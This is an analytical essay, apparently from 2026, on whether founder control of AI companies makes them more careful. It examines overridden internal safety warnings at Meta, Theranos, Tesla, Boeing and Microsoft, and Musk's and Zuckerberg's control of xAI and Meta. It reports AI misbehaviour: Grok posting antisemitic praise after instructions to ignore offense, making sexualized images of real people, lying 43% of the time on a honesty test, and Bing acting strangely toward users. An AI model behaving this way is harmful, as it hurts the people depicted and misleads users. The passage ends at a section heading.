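The model assumes that the judges' estimates are right on average. This is unlikely for founders, even if nobody is overconfident to begin with. Suppose that 1,000 people could each start an AI company, and that doing so would be harmful, with a true value of −1. If their estimates have the same random errors as before, about 840 conclude that the risk is too high and don't start one. The other 160 or so do, and they estimate the value at about +0.5 on average. Each of them might be reasonable, but as a group they are too optimistic by about 1.5, because the people with lower estimates chose not to become founders.

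Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote is skewed toward those who like an idea if it leaves out people who can't act on it only because they once judged it a bad idea and never developed the means. In the example, any five of the 160 founders would vote unanimously to build the technology. The same caution applies to Anthropic's seven co-founders, who hold their majority jointly. Seven people who chose to start the same company are likely to share many of the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among seven strangers.

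Some founders of AI companies, including Elon Musk and the founders of Anthropic, have warned about catastrophe for years. A person can think AI is very dangerous and still start an AI company because they expect others to build it anyway and believe the outcome will be better if their own company is at the front. This reasoning selects for founders who trust their own judgment more than their rivals'. Psychologists find that most people overrate themselves in such comparisons, and if several founders each believe they are the safest person to lead AI development, at most one of them can be right.

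Disagreements that are not about risk can also create companies. Galasso and Simcoe cite work by Klepper and Thompson in which employees leave to start their own firms because they disagree with their employer about a new technology's potential.

Selection also affects investors and hired executives. Investors who think the danger is prohibitive can avoid AI stocks, although index funds buy them whatever anyone believes. Hirshleifer and colleagues suggest that fast-growing companies may deliberately hire overconfident executives. Even a founder who was too optimistic about starting a company could later judge a particular six-month delay correctly after seeing the test results.

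### Shared mistakes among investors and better information among founders

Investors read the same news and analysts' reports, so their errors don't cancel out as well as they would if thousands of them studied a model separately. Few of them study catastrophic risk at all. Suppose their estimates are unbiased but have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. A majority of five such investors would favor the harmful release 27% of the time even if their errors were independent, so a single founder who still favors it 16% of the time would be the safer choice.

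Voting does even worse in a boom. If enthusiasm for AI raised everyone's estimate by 2, each judge would favor the harmful release 84% of the time, and a majority of five would favor it 97% of the time. Voting removes errors that differ from person to person, but it makes the group more certain to act on a large error that everyone shares. A founder who didn't share the enthusiasm could then be the only person able to stop the release, which is the best argument for giving one person the final say. However, Lee and colleagues' findings give little reason to expect that founders will be the ones who don't share it.

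A founder may also know more than any investor, having seen unpublished test results and talked to the people who ran the tests. If this knowledge halves the standard deviation of the founder's errors to 0.5, the chance of a harmful release falls to 2%, slightly lower than with a majority vote of five independent judges with the original errors. But the advantage depends on the founder taking in bad news. INSEAD Knowledge reports that overconfident chief executives respond significantly less to corrective feedback, and so tend to repeat their mistakes.

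Investors and directors sometimes push back against overconfident executives. IR Impact's *CEOs should be confident* describes a study by researchers in Singapore of almost 7,000 transcripts of television interviews with chief executives. The researchers looked for executives who credited good results to their own ability and blamed bad ones on luck or circumstances. Share prices reacted worse to takeovers by executives who did this too much, and directors were more likely to fire them if results disappointed. At Meta or SpaceX, the share price could still fall, but the directors could not fire the founder against his will, so staff who thought he had misjudged an AI model would have to change his mind.

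## Internal risk warnings that company leaders overrode

Staff can change a founder's mind about an AI model only if their warning reaches the founder. In the six-month case, a tester who sees strange behavior tells a team leader, and the warning then goes through the head of safety and a senior executive to the chief executive. If each of the three people in between passes on 80% of serious warnings, the chief executive hears about half of them. People may fail to pass on a warning for ordinary reasons, such as not understanding the problem, having a launch date to meet, or expecting the answer to be no.

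Companies with and without a controlling founder have these same layers of managers. They differ after the chief executive has rejected a warning, because a controlling founder need not fear the board. Regulators, courts and bad publicity can put pressure on both kinds of company.

### Instagram's cosmetic-surgery filters

In late 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, temporarily disabled camera filters that mimicked the effects of cosmetic surgery. Margaret Gould Stewart, the vice president in charge of "responsible innovation", wanted to make the ban permanent. Meta had also convened 18 experts, who advised that beauty filters could harm teenage girls, according to *Are Instagram beauty filters harming teen girls?* (Hinchliffe, 2026). Zuckerberg rejected the ban in 2020. Stewart emailed him that she would support his decision but, "for the record", thought it was wrong.

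Fortune (2023) reported that more than 30 states described this as a veto in a lawsuit against Meta. The states also alleged that Zuckerberg had cited clear demand for the filters and said he had seen no data showing harm. Meta responded that it bans filters that directly promote cosmetic surgery.

Zuckerberg defended the decision in court in February 2026. He said a complete ban would have been "paternalistic", so Meta let people use filters that others had made but would not make or recommend any itself. He called this "the balance we came to" (WYSU, 2026). The warning therefore had some effect. Nobody now disputes that Zuckerberg made the decision, but people still disagree about how much harm the filters did and how seriously he took the evidence. Meta's former head of responsible innovation testified that he had shut out her views, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism,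 Tenn. Jury Hears*, though she added that the company's employees generally mean well about safety.

The courts have not ruled on the filter decision itself. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health and awarded $6 million. She had often used the filters, but her case also covered addictive features in general. Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial* reports that the jurors did not find Zuckerberg credible. The California Attorney General's *Ahead of Opening Statements, Attorney General Bonta Lays Out Case Against Meta* (2026) notes that a judge in the states' case refused in June 2026 to rule for Meta without a trial. That means only that the states had enough evidence to go before a jury.

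Meta settled in August, before Zuckerberg was due to testify. It agreed to pay $17 billion and add protections for children, such as daily time limits and stronger parental controls (Ortutay 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The payment is about 8% of Meta's 2025 revenue and covers claims about many features besides filters. Zuckerberg bears about $2.3 billion of it through his 13.5% stake, and the other shareholders, who could not outvote him, bear the remaining $14.7 billion.

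Most of the filters had disappeared by then for another reason. In January 2025 Meta closed the system that outsiders used to supply them, saying it wanted to focus on other products.

### Facebook's 2018 news-feed change

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's news feed would favor "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over posts from publishers (Fortune, 2018). He presented this as a sacrifice and expected people to spend less time on Facebook. The company's shares fell by more than 4% the next day. This looks like the kind of decision supporters of founder control have in mind.

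Facebook's internal documents show a second motive. Comments and other activity had been falling, and the company feared that people would eventually leave. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes these documents, which are part of a collection the *Wall Street Journal* called the Facebook Files. Facebook measured success with points: one for a like, five for a reaction such as an angry face, and 30 for a substantial comment. An argument with 100 substantial comments therefore counted as much as 3,000 likes.

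After Facebook changed its ranking, time on the site fell and the decline in comments slowed. But the company's data scientists warned in memos that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now spread further. In April 2019, Facebook's researchers reported that the share of negative posts from one Polish party had risen from half to 80%, which they blamed on the new ranking. That month, a data scientist proposed limiting posts that had passed through long chains of strangers.

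Facebook made a related change in spring 2020, but only for civic and health posts in a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. In April Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend it. She wrote that he was willing to test the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the interaction score. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests of a similar measure for political posts.

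This account comes from press reporting based on internal documents, and Stepanov's memo gives only her side of the meeting. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, responded that people will exploit any ranking system and that the company had a team working to limit the damage. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, pointed out that political divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

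In 2020, Zuckerberg received a clear warning with test results and a specific remedy. He had enough votes to accept a loss of user activity, but he declined. In 2018, he had accepted a drop in the time people spent on Facebook. Protection from shareholders made both decisions possible, but the danger in 2020 came from a metric he had chosen himself.

### Theranos before and after Holmes's extra votes

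Theranos claimed that it could run many blood tests on a few drops from a finger. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, did not always have secure control. John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the company, writes in *Bad Blood* (2018) that in 2008 two executives told a director that Holmes had exaggerated the company's revenue prospects. The directors decided to replace her as chief executive, but she talked them out of it, and both executives soon lost their jobs.

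Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director at Theranos, later testified that he told its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, in 2013 that the company's tests were not ready to be offered in Walgreens pharmacies, and that he asked for a delay. The launch went ahead that September. In December, according to the journalist John Carreyrou, Holmes pushed through a change that gave each of her shares 100 votes, after which the board could not hold a valid meeting without her.

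Tyler Shultz, a young Theranos employee, emailed Elizabeth Holmes in 2014 about failed quality checks. Her deputy, Sunny Balwani, sent back a scornful reply, and Shultz resigned. Unlike most employees, Shultz also had family on the board, but his grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, believed Holmes.

The decisive warnings went outside the company. Another former employee, Erika Cheung, wrote to federal regulators in 2015, and their inspectors found problems that put patients in immediate danger. Theranos voided two years of results from its own machines. In 2018 Holmes settled civil fraud charges with the Securities and Exchange Commission without admitting them. As part of the settlement, she agreed to give up control of the company by converting her extra-vote shares into ordinary ones.

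Theranos called Carreyrou's first articles false, and Holmes said at her trial that she had sincerely believed in the technology. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. The fraud against investors is therefore a court finding, but the account of the 2008 board meeting comes from Carreyrou's reporting.

In 2008 the directors had the power to remove Holmes but lost their nerve. By 2013 they no longer had that power. The launch came before Holmes received her extra votes, so they cannot explain it, though she already owned about half the company. The votes help explain why she was still chief executive in June 2018, 32 months after the first article.

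### Tesla's decision to remove radar

In May 2021 Tesla began delivering cars in North America without radar, so their driver-assistance system relied on cameras alone. Former employees told the *Washington Post* for a March 2023 article that some engineers were appalled and feared that rain or bright sunlight could blind the cameras and cause crashes. The engineers asked a former executive how to talk Musk out of the change, but Musk overruled them.

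Musk argued publicly that radar and cameras sometimes disagree, and that cameras are more precise. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, supported him, saying radar had been producing false signals that made cars brake for no reason, for example near bridges.

Complaints about sudden braking nevertheless rose. The *Washington Post* counted 107 complaints to the federal road-safety regulator in about three months, compared with 34 in the previous 22 months. Tesla had many more cars on the road by then, and publicity may have encouraged people to complain. The regulator opened an investigation in 2022, and another in 2024 into crashes in glare, fog and dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. But cars without radar won top awards from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The account of the override comes from press reports citing unnamed sources, and it is unclear whether the engineers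 were right about the overall effect on safety.

Musk owned roughly a fifth of Tesla, which has one vote per share. The board could have overruled or dismissed him, but nothing suggests that it considered doing so. A founder whom investors regard as essential may not need a majority of the votes to get his way. At SpaceX, Musk does have a majority, so he can also stay in charge even if the board stops supporting his decisions on Grok, xAI's chatbot.

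### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing has no controlling founder, and each of its shares carries one vote. Two of its new 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots fought to raise it.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the most detailed account of the warnings. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the plane's flight-control software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked by email whether a single failed sensor could activate the software. It could, but Boeing did not change the design. The committee's staff found that the chief project engineer had approved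 the system without fully understanding it. Boeing had a financial reason to treat the software as a minor change, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed simulator training.

These warnings seem to have stopped with engineers and middle managers, but one about the factory went higher. Edward Pierson, who was a senior manager at the plant where Boeing built the planes, told Congress about its "alarming state" in *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (Pierson, 2019). In June 2018 he wrote to the head of the 737 program that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane", and recommended stopping production so that exhausted workers could catch up. The program head refused. After the first crash, Pierson wrote to the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and in February 2019 to the board. The second plane crashed the next month.

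Boeing replied that no investigator had linked conditions in the factory to the crashes. That is a fair answer to Pierson's suspicion about the cause, but it does not excuse the board for lacking a good way to assess his letter. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue the directors because the facts they alleged, if true, showed that the board had no committee or regular process for overseeing aircraft safety. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

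Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both said the certification had complied with the rules. The committee's staff took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate, and blamed the FAA for poor oversight. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a software fix, yet the agency let the planes keep flying. The report's findings are those of a partisan majority, since Democratic staff wrote it, but they drew on some 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

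Boeing's board dismissed Muilenburg in December 2019, nine months after the second crash.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In the remaining case, Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new AI models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a *New York Times* story republished by NZ Herald that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. He said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

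Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. The company later confirmed that it had used GPT-4, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news site summarizing a *New Yorker* investigation. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. The denial may have been an honest mistake, because Microsoft had also been testing chat features based on older models in India since late 2020, as it told Semafor in 2023.

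Early testers of Microsoft's chatbot had also complained about disturbing conversations before it became notorious for them in February 2023. A Microsoft executive wrote afterward that the chatbot had run in several countries for a year without such complaints, but he later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

No public account names the person at Microsoft who approved the test, or says whether its chief executive or directors knew. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not tell its board about the test. One director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally after a board meeting. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the episode contributed to the board's decision to dismiss Altman in November 2023. OpenAI's board had no authority over Microsoft, and Microsoft's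 shareholders had no way to know there was anything to object to.

### Whether control changed the decision or only the chance of reversing it

| Case | Highest person known to have received the warning | That person's votes | What later limited the harm or reversed the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Zuckerberg | Majority | Meta closed its outside filter system for business reasons |
| News feed | Zuckerberg | Majority | Facebook tested a similar fix for political posts 16 months later |
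| Theranos | Holmes, and one director | About half the equity, then 99% of votes | Federal inspectors |
| Tesla radar | Musk | About a fifth | Nothing so far |
| Boeing | Chief executive and board (about the factory) | No large stake | Regulators grounded the planes |
| Bing in India | The joint safety board | Not applicable | Nothing; a wider release followed |

Shareholders did not reverse the decision by vote in any of these cases. They could not have done so at the companies with controlling founders, and at the others they had too little information or acted too late.

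These cases cannot show which kind of company overrides more warnings, because they became known only after something went wrong or somebody talked. For example, leaders might override 50 of 1,000 serious warnings at founder-controlled companies and 200 of 1,000 at companies with dispersed investors. If reporters uncovered one in ten of the overrides at the founder-controlled companies, because famous founders attract attention, and one in 40 at the others, the public would hear of five from each group, even though the companies with dispersed investors overrode warnings four times as often.

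Nobody has counted the warnings that leaders heeded. When a manager listens to an engineer and prevents a plane crash, it rarely makes the news. Some overrides are also right, since a company that acted on every engineer's worry would never release anything, but people rarely write about the ones that turned out well.

Company leaders do not need founder control to override a warning, since managers at Boeing and Microsoft did so without it. Founder control probably did not determine most of the founders' decisions either. A hired chief executive who thought a ban on filters was paternalistic could have rejected it as Zuckerberg did, and would have had more reason to worry about losing users to rivals.

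The warnings reached the founders Zuckerberg, Holmes and Musk, who each rejected them, whereas the warnings about Boeing's software apparently never reached anyone with the authority to redesign the plane. Founders who involve themselves in product details may hear more bad news than hired chief executives. But reporters also look for stories in which a famous person made the decision, which would produce the same pattern.

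Control more clearly affects what can happen after leaders override a warning. Boeing's directors could remove Muilenburg and eventually did, while Theranos's directors gave up that power and Meta's never had it over Zuckerberg. To prevent harm, though, the decision has to be reversed before the accident. At Boeing, about three years passed between the engineer's question about the sensor and the first crash, and another 132 days passed before the second. The board could have intervened at any point in that time, but the question apparently never reached it.

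## Elon Musk's warnings about AI and his control of xAI

Elon Musk has been giving general warnings about AI since 2014. He also has more secure control of xAI than any other founder of a frontier AI company has over theirs. If fear of catastrophe and freedom from shareholders were enough to make a founder careful, xAI should be one of the most careful developers.

### Warnings before and after OpenAI

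In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". (A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed.) That October he told an audience at MIT that building AI was like summoning a demon, a remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026) revisited in *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*. In July 2017 he told American state governors that AI threatened the existence of civilization and that regulators should act before an accident happened.

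Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. He has long said that an argument with Larry Page prompted this. In April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that it would not exist if Page had not called him a "speciesist", someone who cares more about humans than about possibly sentient machines, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). He also told the jury that he had wanted to prevent companies like Google from having sole control of AI, as Bloomberg reported in *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

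By 2017 Musk was seeking control of OpenAI. Its founders were considering a for-profit subsidiary, and discussed giving him a majority stake and four of 12 board seats, while Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would get one seat each. Musk testified that he expected new investors to dilute his majority quickly. But in a September 2017 email that emerged later in court filings, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the plan could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). Altman testified that Musk also wanted this control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The founders never agreed on the plan, and Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018.

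Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023. About two weeks later he signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. xAI had no model yet, so a pause would have held back its rivals while it caught up. That doesn't prove this was his motive, since he had been asking for regulation for years. When he introduced xAI that July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but since that seemed unrealistic, he would try to build a good version.

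In August 2024 Musk supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. He described the decision as a "tough call". OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it the next month. Because the bill would have applied to xAI too, this is the clearest case of Musk backing a rule that could have cost his own company money.

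### From a benefit corporation to a division of SpaceX

xAI began as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had quietly given up this status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. The status had probably done little to restrain him, because it is mainly shareholders who can enforce such a company's duties, and he was the one in control.

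In March 2025 xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, in a share exchange that Musk said valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. SpaceX then bought xAI in February 2026, also with shares. *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (The Next Web, 2026) put xAI's value at about $250 billion and SpaceX's at $1 trillion, so xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company. Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller in each deal. xAI became a division called SpaceXAI, and *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Musk plans to rename it again.

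When SpaceX listed in June 2026, Musk had about 82% of the votes, almost all of them through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Class B holders elect a majority of the board on their own. *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026) reproduces the prospectus wording, under which Musk "will only be subject to removal" as a director, chairman and chief executive if holders of most of the Class B votes approve. Wang and Binnie reported similar wording in April from an earlier version of the filing. SpaceX's directors therefore have no power to dismiss Musk, whereas Meta's directors could vote to dismiss Zuckerberg but could expect him to replace them.

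Musk could also sell most of his stock without losing this protection, because he needs a majority of the Class B stock, not of the whole company. *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2026) makes this point and two others. SpaceX has committed to keeping Musk in his posts, but he has not committed to spending any particular amount of time on them. And if he died or became incapacitated, control would presumably pass to heirs or trustees whom SpaceX has not named. An investor who trusts Musk's judgment about AI risk therefore cannot assess the judgment of the next person in control.

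### Grok's antisemitic posts and Grok 4's missing safety report

On July 8, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the posts and apologized four days later. It blamed a code change, separate from the underlying model, that had been active for 16 hours. It said the change included instructions for Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about causing offense. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please its users.

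This explanation is plausible, and nobody has shown that Musk approved the code. But he had complained in June that Grok was repeating the traditional media, and a few days before the posts, xAI had openly instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well supported.

xAI released its next model, Grok 4, the day after the posts. It did so without a safety report, the document (often called a system card or model card) in which developers describe a model's dangerous capabilities and how they tested for them. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized the omission. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results. xAI published a model card on August 20, six weeks after the release.

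xAI published its risk management framework on the same day, about three months later than it had promised. The framework has numerical limits, which outsiders can check more easily than general promises. Grok should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, such as those for help with biological or chemical weapons. To address the risk of losing control of a model, Grok should lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict what they believe. Grok 4 lied 43% of the time, which met the limit. Nobody has a very good test for loss of control, but a founder who feared it would presumably want a stricter limit.

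At the OpenAI trial, Musk tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the questioning, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). When OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked about a "safety card", Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?" Ars Technica counts this as a stumble because xAI publishes such documents. But "safety card" is only an informal name for them, so his answer is weak evidence of how well he knows xAI's testing.

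### Sexualized images of real people

In late December 2025, many X users started asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or less clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, estimated, based on a sample, that Grok made about three million sexualized images in 11 days.

Musk first responded to some of the bikini pictures with laughing emojis, then warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. He said he knew of no naked images of minors. On January 9 X began allowing only paying users to generate images through Grok's replies, and on January 14 it said it was stopping Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation. As at Theranos and Boeing, the pressure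 came from governments rather than shareholders.

CNN reported that Musk had been "really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image generator at a meeting some weeks earlier, and that three members of xAI's small safety team had recently left. A former employee told The Verge that Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he saw safety measures as a kind of censorship. These sources are anonymous and may have grievances, and neither account shows that Musk told anyone to allow sexualized images of real people. But the accounts fit his habit of settling product questions himself, as he did with Tesla's radar. When critics noted that xAI had no safety department, he answered that safety was everyone's job.

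The products are also consistent with these accounts. SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode brought heightened risks, including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". It disclosed class actions and investigations over explicit images of adults and sexualized images of children, a large privacy inquiry in Ireland, and an American inquiry into how several companies' chatbots interact with young users. It also said it had already lost access to some markets. Companies must disclose such risks before selling shares, so disclosing them is not an admission that the allegations are true, but the filing shows that SpaceX knew the modes could harm its business and was still offering them in June 2026.

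These incidents are far from catastrophic, and a company could be careless about offensive images but strict about biological weapons. They are better evidence of who sets Grok's limits than of how xAI would handle a model that might escape its control.

Stock-market pressure cannot explain any of them, because neither xAI nor SpaceX had listed yet. Musk was also willing to lose money. SpaceX reported that its AI division, which includes X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, more than the $4.4 billion that its satellite internet business earned. Capital spending on AI rose from $0.5 billion in 2023 to $12.7 billion in 2025, and was $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Musk accepted these losses to catch up with rivals, and publishing a safety report on time would have cost almost nothing by comparison.

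Musk still needs investors to fund spending on this scale. Fortune (2026) reported that more than three-quarters of the money from the listing was already committed, largely to repaying debt and buying radio spectrum, which left less than $18 billion for AI. SpaceX has also contracted for computing capacity that it must pay for whether or not it uses it, so a long delay to a model would now be more expensive.

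### What Musk said in 2026

Musk told the jury in April that AI "could kill us all", according to Roytburg (2026). He also testified that the people building AGI should not have to produce financial returns. When Savitt asked whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk, Musk said it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had that risk too. He said he had no objection to for-profit AI companies, only to turning a charity into one.

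Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers pointed out to Musk's lawyers that he was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the dangers he described. She added that people did not want to entrust humanity's future to Musk, and told both sides to leave AI's dangers out of the trial, Ortutay reports in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). The jury found for OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Given the judge's instruction, the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI or xAI is the safer steward.

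In August SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding company Cursor. Musk told Cursor's staff that his AI business had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. He reportedly added that AI will inevitably become impossible for humans to control, so SpaceX must build it before other companies do. Pearl's *Not 'Used to Losing'* (2026) notes that the account comes from five anonymous insiders.

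Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objects that if nobody can control an AI, it shouldn't matter who builds it. That doesn't follow, because the builder might still influence what the AI wants, much as parents influence children who later stop obeying them. Musk has argued since 2023 that an AI built to seek the truth would probably spare humans because it would find them interesting. This is a very speculative basis for a safety plan, but it is coherent.

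In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to leave more time between major advances so that they could test new models properly. Musk said within hours that he agreed, according to *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026). In October he again compared humanity to a boot loader for machine intelligence. This time he suggested that humanity might consider it a success if superintelligence spread beyond Earth, though he still expressed concern about safety, according to *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

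By November, Musk was mocking Anthropic because it might create the superintelligence it fears. At the time, Anthropic was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026). That is $15 billion a year, or about 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

### Why xAI's conduct might not match his warnings

Musk may believe that a rival's AI would be more dangerous than his own. If so, he should build quickly, seek control for himself and support rules that slow everyone down, all of which he has done. But he should also take any precaution that barely slows xAI, since his reason for competing is that his AI would be safer. Releasing Grok 4's test results and having Grok refuse to undress real people in images would hardly have slowed the company's research. Selling Anthropic, a rival, $15 billion of computing power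 a year is also hard to reconcile with this belief, unless the money helps xAI more than the computing power helps Anthropic.

An unusual idea of safety could explain some of this. If Musk thinks the main danger is an AI trained to lie in order to be polite, he would consider it safer to put fewer limits on Grok's opinions. That might explain the instruction about politically incorrect claims, but not the images or the missing report.

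Even if he is right that his AI would be safer, competing could still make the world less safe. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a rival leads and 10% if xAI does, and that xAI has a 30% chance of leading. By competing, xAI lowers the overall risk from 20% to 17%. If the extra competition makes every company hurry and adds four points, the risk ends up at 21%. (These numbers are invented.)

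Musk's estimates of the risk have hardly moved since he started giving them, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that he has become less worried. He put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% or 20% in March 2024, and at 20% in February 2025. Two later reports are second-hand. Sina's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！* (2026) reports that an interviewer from *The Economist* asked him in July 2026 whether the risk was still 10% to 20%, and he did not deny it. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz said in September that Musk had given him the same range. Musk gave no figures in 2014 or 2017, so his estimate may have fallen before 2024.

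Musk's attitude to the risk seems to have changed more than his estimate of it. At the launch of Grok 4, he said AI would probably be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". According to Sina's headline, he told people not to press stop and to enjoy the journey. His October remark about superintelligence is also closer to the view he attributes to Page than to his own view in 2014. A founder can still believe there is a 20% chance of disaster but become much more willing to accept that risk, either because it seems unavoidable or because the other outcomes seem so good.

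Self-interest alone could justify considerable caution for a founder who puts the total risk at 20%. In the example of the $40 billion delay, the founder came out ahead financially if waiting cut the risk by 2.7 percentage points. At 20%, a founder would only have to believe that six months of testing would remove about a seventh of the risk.

The least flattering explanation is that Musk's stated beliefs have little effect on what he does. If so, he would warn most loudly about AI that other people control, and xAI would take precautions late or under outside pressure. Savitt implied in court that Musk's concern grew whenever someone else was in charge. KTVU reported that an OpenAI employee also testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" for challenging Musk over AI safety. xAI's delayed framework and its retreat over images fit the prediction about precautions.

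Musk's support for SB 1047 is the best evidence against this explanation, though a company that trails its rivals may not mind a law that also binds them. Stronger evidence would be a case in which he held back a Grok model because of catastrophic risk while rivals released theirs, but no such case is publicly known.

Fear of rivals is probably the best explanation for why Musk builds AI, but it does not explain why xAI took so few precautions when they were easy to take. His agreement with Amodei may help show how much his beliefs matter. If he mainly fears what his rivals would do, he should accept a limit that binds both SpaceX and its rivals, and no shareholder could stop him.

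## Mark Zuckerberg's authority over AI risk at Meta

Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta is nearly as secure as Musk's control of xAI, but the two men started with opposite views of the danger from AI. In 2017 Zuckerberg dismissed talk of an AI catastrophe. He has since taken some of the risks more seriously, and Meta's policies have changed direction several times.

### What Zuckerberg can decide alone

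On October 20, 2026, seven companies through which Zuckerberg holds stock approved a new charter for Meta. Together they had 56.1% of the votes, enough to approve it in writing without a shareholder meeting, according to Meta's *Information Statement* (2026). In January 2027, Meta will create non-voting Class C stock and give every shareholder one Class C share for each share they own.

Half of Meta's shares will then carry no votes. If Zuckerberg sold all his Class C stock, his stake would fall from about 13.5% of the company to about 6.7%, but he would keep every vote. By Bebchuk and Kastiel's formula, the largest loss to the company that he would accept for a $100 million private benefit would rise from $741 million to about $1.5 billion. He may not plan to sell. A committee of independent directors recommended the change, and Meta's stated reasons include raising capital and paying employees.

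Zuckerberg holds 60.8% of Meta's votes, and his share is higher at annual meetings because some other shareholders don't vote. Attendance figures in Meta (2026), a filing on the May meeting, imply that he had about 66% of the votes present. He can therefore elect or remove any director and defeat any shareholder proposal. Meta warns investors that his control will "limit or preclude" their influence, and critics quote this phrase in PRI's *Disclosure of voting results based on class of shares at Meta*.

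Zuckerberg also sets Meta's AI strategy, as chief executive and chairman. Meta still has to obey laws and court orders, and researchers can leave for rivals. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, who had worked there since 2013, left in late 2025 to found a start-up. Nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from its millions of advertisers, but they rarely act together. More than 1,000 joined a boycott over hate speech in July 2020, yet revenue grew by 22% that quarter. The share price may restrain him more, as it seemed to after the Altimeter letter.

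### From "irresponsible" warnings to a balance of power

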